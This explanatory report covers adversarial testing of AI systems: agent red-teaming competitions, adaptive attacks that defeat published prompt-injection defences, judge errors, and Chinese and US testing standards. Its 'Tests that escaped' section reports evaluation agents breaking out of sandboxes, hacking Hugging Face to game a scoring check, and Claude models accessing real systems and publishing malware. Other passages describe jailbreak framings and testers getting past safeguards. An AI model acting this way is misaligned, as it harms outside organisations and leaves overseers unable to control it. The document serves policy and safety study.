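These scores are for models from late 2025, most of which developers have since replaced. Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models may well be harder to attack. When the researchers replayed their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, nobody had developed attacks specifically for Gemini 3 Pro, which gave it an advantage.

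Greater ability alone doesn't seem to make a model robust. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant, although with 13 models only a strong correlation would have been significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

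### Published defences against adaptive attacks

Many designers of defences for language models have repeated the mistakes that earlier researchers made with image classifiers, by testing against fixed lists of old attacks or running a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

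The table gives one example of each kind of defence.

| Kind of defence | Example | Idea | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of it | Above 95% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Have a separate classifier look for attacks in the input | 71% |
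| Secret check | MELON | Run the agent again with a different request and see whether it takes the same actions | 95% |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% for Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and code.

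Nasr and colleagues warn against using these percentages to rank the defences, because they followed each paper's own test procedure and the procedures differed. They also gave the attacker a large computing budget, as security researchers usually do, so the percentages don't predict how often a casual attacker would succeed. Filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

The team included several of the people who had broken image defences years earlier, but the gradient-based attacks they had relied on were less effective on text. An attacker cannot adjust a word slightly, only replace it with another, and the effects are hard to predict. The researchers had more success with programs that propose attacks, score the results and build on the better ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time,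 while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

Adversarial testing of language models is hard to standardize. As of late 2025, a fixed package of attacks like AutoAttack would have missed failures that human testers found, but skilled testers are expensive and vary widely in ability. Two laboratories could follow the same procedure and get different results because one had hired better testers.

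### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read 1.8 million conversations, so testers usually have a program, often a language model, decide which attacks succeeded. The program's mistakes matter most when the model being tested is robust.

Suppose five of 1,000 attempts really succeed, a rate of 0.5%. If the judge recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, it will count about four real successes and 20 false ones, for a reported rate of 2.4%. If 500 of 1,000 attempts on a much weaker model succeeded, the same judge would count 400 real successes and ten false ones, for a reported rate of 41%. Attempts succeed 100 times as often against the weaker model, but the reported rates differ by a factor of only 17.

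Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. If s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the true rate is (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f). Testers can estimate s and f by checking a sample by hand. With a robust model, however, a small error in f can change the result substantially. If f were 2.4% instead of 2%, a reported rate of 2.4% would be consistent with no real successes.

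Automated attacks make the problem worse, because a program that tries to maximise the judge's score may produce failed attacks that the judge scores as successes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

Agents are somewhat easier to judge than chatbots, because a simple program can check whether the agent sent the file or deleted the email. Dziemian and colleagues used such a check in most scenarios and added a second judge, which scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. They set the passing threshold at 7 based on experience from earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data, so it is hard to say how much a threshold of 6 or 8 would have changed the rates.

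The 2025 competition let participants appeal the automated judge's decisions to human experts. Appeals probably caught some successful attacks that the judge had missed, but participants had no reason to appeal when it wrongly accepted an attack. Two countries that want comparable results would need to use the same judge, or at least have their judges score the same sample of conversations and compare the scores.

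### Leaked tests

Publishing an attack makes it a weaker test of a chatbot, as it does for a camera. Developers may even train on the attack by accident, because much of their training text comes from the internet.

The organisers of both competitions therefore kept most of their attacks private. Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and the testing software, but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. A Chinese laboratory could run the same scenarios with its own attacks, but it would have to ask Gray Swan for an evaluation that uses the full collection. The organisers gave the complete data to UK AISI and CAISI, and gave participating developers the attacks on their own models. Developers need those attacks to fix the weaknesses, but attacks they have trained on are of little use for testing their next model.

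Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this problem evaluation awareness and has raised it with NIST.

### Tests that escaped

Some tests measure how well an agent can carry out a cyberattack. Developers usually run them with safeguards switched off, to find out how much harm the model could do. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to keep the agent away from real systems. In July 2026, two leading American developers disclosed that this isolation had failed.

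The more serious case involved OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that were supposed to work alone used an internal service as a message board and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

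OpenAI concludes that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the correct answer but had read online that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the program did not include. A few agents refused to take part.

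OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an internal team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI repaired the service in early July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings in May and June.

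OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and restricted their internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tool use. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test against a new one.

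After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out.

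The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, decided that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into its target and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

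Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended. But it later wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stays within bounds.

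Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and then resumed them with new safeguards, Reuters reported on 31 August. It suspended some of its riskier training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and planned new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

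Closing the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents, but some testers leave it open on purpose to make the test more realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that UK AISI did this in a test of Claude Mythos 5, and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A standard for agent tests should therefore require testers to state which systems the agent can reach, who is watching the run and who can stop it. If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of such a test, the agent could easily break into a system in the other country, whose government might not believe it was an accident.

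## China's national standards for testing AI

Since August 2023, China has had a national standard for testing machine-learning systems against attack. It covers machine learning in general, including face-recognition gates and chatbots. Separate requirements for generative AI services cover their training data and outputs, and some of the failures these requirements target are political.

### The machine-learning standard

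*Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), usually cited as GB/T 42888-2023, took effect on 1 March 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it with the Standardization Administration, and TC260 managed the drafting. SAMR lists more than 30 drafting organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and the People's Public Security University. Many of them build or use the kinds of system that the standard covers.

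It is a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies by itself, but it is also meant as a reference for regulators' assessments.

The standard divides the "algorithm providers" it addresses into technology providers, who develop algorithms, and service providers, who use them to offer services. Siddiqui and colleagues thought the duty to run adversarial tests appeared to fall on service providers. But the standard has separate chapters of requirements and assessment methods for technology and for services, so technology providers are probably not exempt. A shopping site that rents a model from another company usually can't see the model's parameters, so it can't run a white-box test. The developer would have to run the test or give a tester access to the parameters.

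The standard calls for white-box tests, among others. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a range of scenarios, from attackers who have access only to a model's inputs and outputs to attackers with full control of its internals. Suppose testers try to get 100 impostors through a face-recognition gate by giving them specially printed glasses. Three get through when the testers know nothing about the software, and 60 when they have a copy of it. The owner needs both results to learn that the gate's security depends heavily on keeping the software secret.

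"Full control" could also mean that an attacker can change a model's parameters, while white-box access usually means only that the attacker can read them. Reading the parameters helps an attacker calculate better attacks, but changing them could let the attacker plant a hidden fault. American and Chinese testers would need to agree on which kind of access they mean before comparing white-box results.

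The annexes on "algorithmic recommendation services" take up about half of the standard's pages. SAMR applies the term to algorithms that generate content, push personalised items, rank things, search and filter, or make scheduling decisions, so it covers both chatbots and apps that assign drivers to passengers. Attacks on these services have little in common. Someone attacking a ranking system might create a thousand fake customers, while a driver might send a scheduling app a false location. A single attack budget or success measure would hardly suit both, so testers need a threat model for each type of service.

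The last chapter sets out the assessment process: preparation, a test plan, the tests, a conclusion and a report. Writing the plan in advance could prevent some of the mistakes made with image classifiers, whose designers often chose attacks that their own defences happened to stop. For this to work, the plan must specify the attacks and the budget, and someone other than the designer must have a say in both.

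Much of the work on the standard probably predates the chatbot boom. TC260's *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021) appears to be an earlier draft, since nearly all of its 18 drafting organisations also worked on the final version. CSET, which translated the draft, describes it as guidance for developers and procedures for assessing algorithms' vulnerability to cyberattack.

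A provincial industry body has since written a standard with a chapter on adversarial attack methods. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (四川省网络空间安全协会, 2025) states in its drafting notes that the standard is consistent with GB/T 42888-2023. A research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group led the work. The standard has separate requirements and assessment methods for generative algorithms and for discriminative ones, such as image classifiers, which sort or judge inputs. The final text, T/CSAS 0030-2025, took effect on 29 December 2025. As an association standard, it has less authority than a national one, but Chinese drafters could use it as a starting point for more detailed national test methods.

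### Requirements for generative AI services

China's interim measures on generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment for generative services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, according to the rule quoted by Jia Kai, a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. The news outlet Domino Theory reports a broader requirement, that companies must submit all AI models to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for content tests before release. Under the wording Jia quotes, a tool that a factory uses only to write its own maintenance reports would presumably be exempt.

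The measures require an assessment. In February 2024, TC260 set out much of what that assessment involves in the *Basic Safety Requirements* (TC260-003), which cover training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. According to Jia, this was the first document from a national body in China to specify what an assessment of algorithm safety should examine and by what criteria.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that the standard requires a range of evaluations before release and monitoring for safety problems once the service is running. Providers must also keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it for users, to prevent leaks and improper access. This separation is a security measure in the ordinary English sense, useful whatever a country's rules on speech.

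Other parts of the Chinese system are explicitly political. TC260's 2023 white paper on AI safety standards, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, lists online ideological security first among the new risks of generative AI, ahead of data security and personal information. Under China's 2021 rules, algorithms should promote "Core Socialist Values", as Domino Theory reports, and rules on labelling training data help keep politically sensitive material from influencing a model's answers. A provider preparing for an assessment therefore has to guard against insults to the Party as well as instructions for making malicious software, which TC260-003 also mentions.

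### A pass rule with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory tests a chatbot under the rule in the table. The thresholds, question counts and results are invented, and the thresholds are not TC260's.

| Test | Questions | Pass rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to draw out banned content | 500 | At least 95% of answers acceptable | 480 acceptable (96%) |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 200 | At least 95% refused | 194 refused (97%) |
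| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 200 | At most 5% refused | 8 refused (4%) |

The chatbot passes all three tests. The third is needed because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second. To pass both, a developer has to teach the model to distinguish a request for bomb-making instructions from a question about the history of explosives.

The true rate behind the 96% on the first test could be below the threshold, because a 500-question test has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way. A chatbot whose true rate was 94% would have about a 20% chance of passing. If the company could retake the test with new questions and report only its best result, three tries would give it about an even chance. A pass rule should therefore limit retakes, or at least require companies to report them.

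A chatbot can also pass overall despite a serious weakness in one category. If the first test has ten categories of 50 questions each, and all 20 unacceptable answers concern malicious software, the chatbot fails 40% of the questions in that category and still passes. The drafters could set a threshold for every category, but 50 questions give only a rough estimate. For a chatbot whose true rate of acceptable answers is 95%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so a fair test would need many more questions.

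### Where content tests and robustness tests overlap

All three tests in the example use plain questions, so they measure whether the chatbot follows the content rules when users ask directly. This is closer to reliability than to robustness, which the laboratory can test only by attacking the chatbot.

It could do this with the same questions. Suppose the testers take the 194 questions that the chatbot refused and write ten jailbreaks for each, for instance by presenting the request as part of a novel or translating it into another language. At least one jailbreak works for 74 of the questions, or 38%. The chatbot is therefore not very robust, even though it refused 97% of the questions when the testers asked them plainly.

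This procedure tests both content control and robustness. The list of forbidden questions reflects a government's view of what a chatbot should not produce, but an American laboratory could replace the questions about Party rule and keep the rest.

The 38% alone would be of limited use to that laboratory, though. Suppose 120 of the 194 questions were political and the other 74 concerned crimes and weapons. If the jailbreaks worked on 60 of the political questions and 14 of the others, the success rates would be 50% and 19%. The American laboratory would want the 19%, but could calculate it only if the Chinese laboratory published results by category.

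Results on political questions could still be useful abroad. A trick that gets a chatbot to criticise an official may also get it to write malicious software, because the trick might work against refusals in general. This would not always hold, since a developer may have trained the model much harder to refuse on one subject than on another. If the jailbreaks were shared, the other side could test whether they work on other subjects.

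### CAICT's benchmark and severe misuse

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank linked to the industry ministry, runs a safety benchmark for language models. Siddiqui and colleagues report that it checks more than 20 items and uses AI models to help with the evaluations. CAICT originally listed one item, hazardous chemicals, under content security as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. It later renamed the category to refer to bottom lines and red lines.

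A content test checks whether an answer contains forbidden information. For chemical and biological weapons, the US documents that Siddiqui and colleagues examined focus instead on what testers call uplift, which is how much easier AI makes the weapons to build compared with what people could already do using the internet. Testers could measure uplift by giving two groups of people the same harmless stand-in task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing the results.

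The two tests can give different results. A chatbot that names a toxic chemical found in any encyclopedia might fail a content test while providing almost no uplift. Another chatbot might refuse every question that mentions a weapon, and so pass the content test, but be much more dangerous because it helps someone troubleshoot a laboratory procedure without being told its purpose. Trying more jailbreaks would not necessarily reveal this problem, because the user may not need to ask any forbidden questions.

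A 2024 update of TC260's generative AI requirements mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain the removal, which does not by itself show that Chinese officials had stopped worrying about the risk. The researchers also found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human control, although far less than in the United States. They collected their documents in April 2024, so CAICT and others may well test for more of these dangers now.

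### Newer standards and guidance

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers AI risks more generally and sets out principles and safety guidelines, mainly for the private sector. Such principles can influence what later standards cover, but laboratories can't use them as test procedures.

A separate series of national standards covers the evaluation of large models. According to its second part, GB/T 45288.2-2025 (*人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法*, or "Evaluation metrics and methods"), the series exists because organisations in China and abroad have produced more than a hundred large models and leaderboards, and users struggle to judge which products are good. Part 2 is for developers, companies that build services on the models, and customers. It covers the models' capabilities, so a high score under it would not be evidence that a model resists attack.

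In January 2026, TC260 published a draft guide to the security of AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* ("General principles"). Its drafters include two of China's largest banks and government centres for health, education, transport and emergency management. The threat model for an AI system in a bank or hospital can differ considerably from that for a public chatbot. For example, a patient's file might contain a prompt injection, and the person harmed might never have used the system. Officials who run hospitals and banks are better placed than a general standards committee to know which failures would do the most damage. The guide is meant as practical technical advice, so any tests based on it would be voluntary unless a regulator required them.

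### The case for and against the Chinese approach

The best argument for China's approach is its breadth. The adversarial testing requirements that Siddiqui and colleagues found in China apply to AI systems in general, while the American ones focused on powerful general-purpose models. Fooling a face-recognition gate or a traffic system can cause serious harm even if no frontier model is involved. A national standard also gives smaller companies, which may have no red team, a starting point.

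Critics can reasonably object that companies will prepare for the test. If a regulator uses the same questions for every model, developers will eventually learn them and train on them. Even if the questions stay secret, a company can train its model to refuse anything that sounds like them. Drawing fresh questions from a large collection makes memorisation harder, but a model could still do well on plain questions and fail against the first competent jailbreak. Adding adaptive attacks would address this, but they cost more and are harder to standardise.

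The other main objection concerns severe misuse. A provider could put a lot of effort into testing political content, because failures there could get it into trouble with the regulator, and much less into measuring whether its model helps someone make a weapon. Chinese developers do not seem to lack information about such testing. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a white paper by Tencent refers to the model evaluations American companies conduct. Technical papers from Baichuan, another Chinese developer, report tests of capabilities and alignment but none of dangerous capabilities.

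Jia partly defends TC260-003 as a starting point, arguing that China can gain experience only by using it and then adding to it and adjusting it. He also warns that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors interpret and apply it. Domino Theory reports that Xue Lan, a Chinese public policy scholar, calls the country's wider strategy "agile governance", meaning a changing collection of rules aimed at particular harms. This is a decent reply to the complaint that the standards are incomplete, provided that TC260 adds the missing tests. However, a later draft omitted chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that revisions don't always expand what the standards cover.

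Chinese experts may also resist filling the gap with an American test. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging methods for evaluation and red teaming, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But she wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept being drawn into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. An American proposal to add uplift tests would probably have a better chance if the United States also agreed to try part of the Chinese standards, such as adversarial tests for ranking and scheduling systems.

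## American guidance and government testing before release

The US government does not set a passing score for AI models. NIST publishes voluntary guidance on attacks and evaluations. Anyone can read it, including Chinese laboratories. The government also tests some advanced American models before release if their developers agree. The newest of these tests use a classified benchmark.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

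NIST's main reference work on attacks is a taxonomy with the number AI 100-2. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition, classify attacks by five features. The table applies them to two attacks from earlier sections. (Predictive systems, such as image classifiers, choose a label or a number, while generative systems produce text, images or other content.)

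| Feature | Categories | Tape on a road sign | Malicious email to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Put the system out of action (availability), make it do the wrong thing (integrity), extract private information (privacy) or, for generative systems, get round limits on their use (misuse) | Integrity | Privacy, if the agent forwards the user's files |
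| Capability | Control of training data, the model, its code, its inputs or material it reads, or only the ability to send queries | Control of an input | Control of material the model reads |
| Knowledge | White-box, black-box or something in between (grey-box) | Black-box | Black-box |

Most kinds of attack also have a code. For example, altering a classifier's input is NISTAML.022, and prompt injection through outside material is NISTAML.015. Codes need no translation, so a Chinese laboratory could use them in its own reports. But NISTAML.015 appears under availability, integrity and privacy attacks, so a report would also have to state the attacker's goal.

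The stage of an attack matters because some attacks begin long before a tester sees the system. Suppose someone adds pictures of 30 speed-limit signs, each bearing a small yellow sticker and labelled as 80, to a camera maker's training data. The finished camera reads ordinary signs correctly but reads a limit of 30 as 80 whenever the sticker is present. Vassilev and colleagues call this backdoor poisoning. Testers who receive only the finished camera could discover the sticker's effect only by luck or a very good search, so a standard might also need to cover where the training data came from.

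Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the study found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. Testers should therefore try these simple methods as well as white-box attacks.

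The taxonomy also covers defences. For image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues consider three approaches resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of the network mathematically. All three have drawbacks, and formal verification is hard to apply to large networks. For language models, they offer no complete defence against prompt injection. They suggest that designers assume some injections will work, and so limit the damage these can do, for instance by using several models with different permissions.

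Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Finding that prompt could still be very difficult. They therefore see value in adversarial testing before release, because fixing the easier weaknesses can make an attack not worth the effort. They add that organisations may need other protections when a failure would be serious.

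### Why a vocabulary is not a test method

Of the six parts of an adversarial test, NIST's taxonomy helps with the attacker's goal and access, but it doesn't set a budget, a scoring rule or a reporting format. A laboratory could describe an attack fully in NIST's terms and still leave out most of what another laboratory needs to repeat the test. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, the old attack and the far more successful new one would have the same classification.

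Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods, and they call for standardised benchmarks. They also want researchers to report robustness alongside other qualities. If one defence is 90% accurate on ordinary pictures and 50% accurate under attack, and another is 85% and 60% accurate, neither is better for every purpose. The taxonomy does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use.

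### Guidance on running evaluations

NIST has begun to publish guidance on evaluation methods, but most of it is in draft and concerns ordinary benchmarks. CAISI released the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. All are voluntary, so the document does not require testers to record anything. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

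The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so red teaming still lacks such guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network on AI measurement, also excludes red teaming.

A companion report on uncertainty, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators have to choose which they are measuring and explain how they treat uncertainty.

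The margin of error can differ greatly depending on whether accuracy is measured on the benchmark itself or on the larger subject its questions represent. Suppose a model always answers the same 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and fails the other 40. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 80% with no uncertainty, since every rerun gives the same score. If the 200 questions are a random sample of a larger subject, its accuracy on that subject is 80% with a margin of about 5.5 points either way. Narrowing this margin would require new questions, since the model's results on the original 200 would not change.

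Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tried statistical models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Their method also estimates how difficult each question is, which can reveal more about a benchmark than an average score. The method would help less with red teaming because red teaming has no random sample.

In August 2026, NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, on designing evaluations. According to ANSI (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own needs instead of using a "one-size-fits-all" test. This makes sense for a hospital whose system faces unusual risks. But like NIST's risk framework, the draft would not by itself make American and Chinese scores comparable.

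NIST also launched a voluntary testing programme, AITE, in July. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that AITE will start with models that handle both images and text, and that it keeps its test data hidden from models before testing. Hiding the data does not by itself make a test adversarial.

Guidance on agent security seems to be at an earlier stage. CAISI has asked the public for information on the subject, a step that agencies take before deciding what to recommend. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) mentions a response that the group had already submitted.

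### From reporting duties to voluntary tests

Government involvement in testing began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. The order did not require models to reach any particular score. It also told NIST to develop guidelines for red teaming.

Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST that November to create measures that businesses could use to test systems before launch, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. In January 2025, the institute was taking comments on the second draft of a guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models. President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month, removing the reporting duty.

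In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would be renamed CAISI and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which included voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. CAISI was also to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in foreign systems, which led to its reports on Chinese models.

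Testing before release continued after the new name and the change of tone. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI's agreements with major developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). Developers were not legally required to take part.

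### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War, decides which models qualify. NIST, which writes the public guidance, has only a consulting role.

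The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works as follows:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

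The order sets no condition for any later public release, and it states that this section of the order must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order counts the window of up to 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which can come before the public release. King & Spalding, another law firm, instead describes the window as up to 30 days before public release.

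A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The 30-day maximum should be ample for running an automated benchmark. It leaves less room for a red team, which has to study a new model's safeguards and invent attacks on them, and may get less than the full 30 days.

The order's benchmark measures how well a model can attack other systems, so a high score signals danger. It does not measure robustness, such as whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal from using that ability, or whether a malicious email could hijack an agent that runs on the model. A model on either side of the threshold could be easy or hard to jailbreak. The government could test safeguards during the 30 days, but the order does not direct it to.

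On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the framework was finished by its deadline and talks on the next steps had begun. The White House has denied that it is overseeing AI models. In a statement that King & Spalding quote, it said such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

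Lawyers writing on Mondaq argue that participation, though voluntary, may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That seems plausible for a company that sells to the government, but less so for a small or foreign developer.

In late September, six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They committed to internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The one-page accord commits the companies to meet regularly to establish standards, and those meetings could produce more detailed test methods.

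### Criticisms and answers

Outsiders cannot check the government's cyber tests because the benchmark is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that high-stakes AI outputs should not be accepted on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the treatment of uncertainty, which the government could publish without revealing any questions. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

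CAISI's own results have also become harder to obtain. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research, had lost staff and had no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

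Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters say a closer connection to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The center could gain influence and lose independence at the same time. Publishing its methods and results would make interference easier to detect.

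The order's staged release is also poorly suited to open-weight models, though the order does not exclude them. A developer can offer a closed model to a few partners first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once anyone can download a model's parameters, however, the developer can't recall it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Chinese developers release many of their models this way and have little reason to submit them to the NSA first. American officials can still test these models after release, but by then a warning can't prevent their spread.

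Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, has responded to the complaint that the government relies too much on companies' own claims. In an October interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the force was considering how the government could verify those claims independently. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to check and enforce compliance. He also pointed to existing product-liability law and argued that slowing American development would not stop other countries. These ideas were under discussion, and he announced no new testing requirement.

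In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, independently and covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by asking for help with planning terrorist attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four resisted to some degree, but the testers got past each one's safeguards. Outside experts judged the resulting plans viable.

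GAO ran one test per model, using two scenarios, and did not reveal which model received which. The tests showed that the safeguards could fail, but they did not establish how often this happens or which model was most resistant, and they did not measure uplift. GAO withheld its prompts for good reason, but another laboratory cannot repeat the tests without them. The June order's cyber benchmark would not cover the scenarios, which involved explosives and physical damage to the electricity grid.

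### The American arrangement and a mandatory pass rate

The table compares the American arrangement with a simple mandatory system, in which a regulator sets a pass rate such as the 95% in the earlier chatbot example. China's pass rates differ from this in some details.

| Question | American arrangement | Mandatory pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, an outside auditor if the developer has signed the accord, and the government if the developer agrees | The developer or an approved laboratory, following the regulator's rules |
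| What is public? | NIST's general guidance, but not the cyber benchmark | The procedure and the pass rate, though perhaps not the questions |
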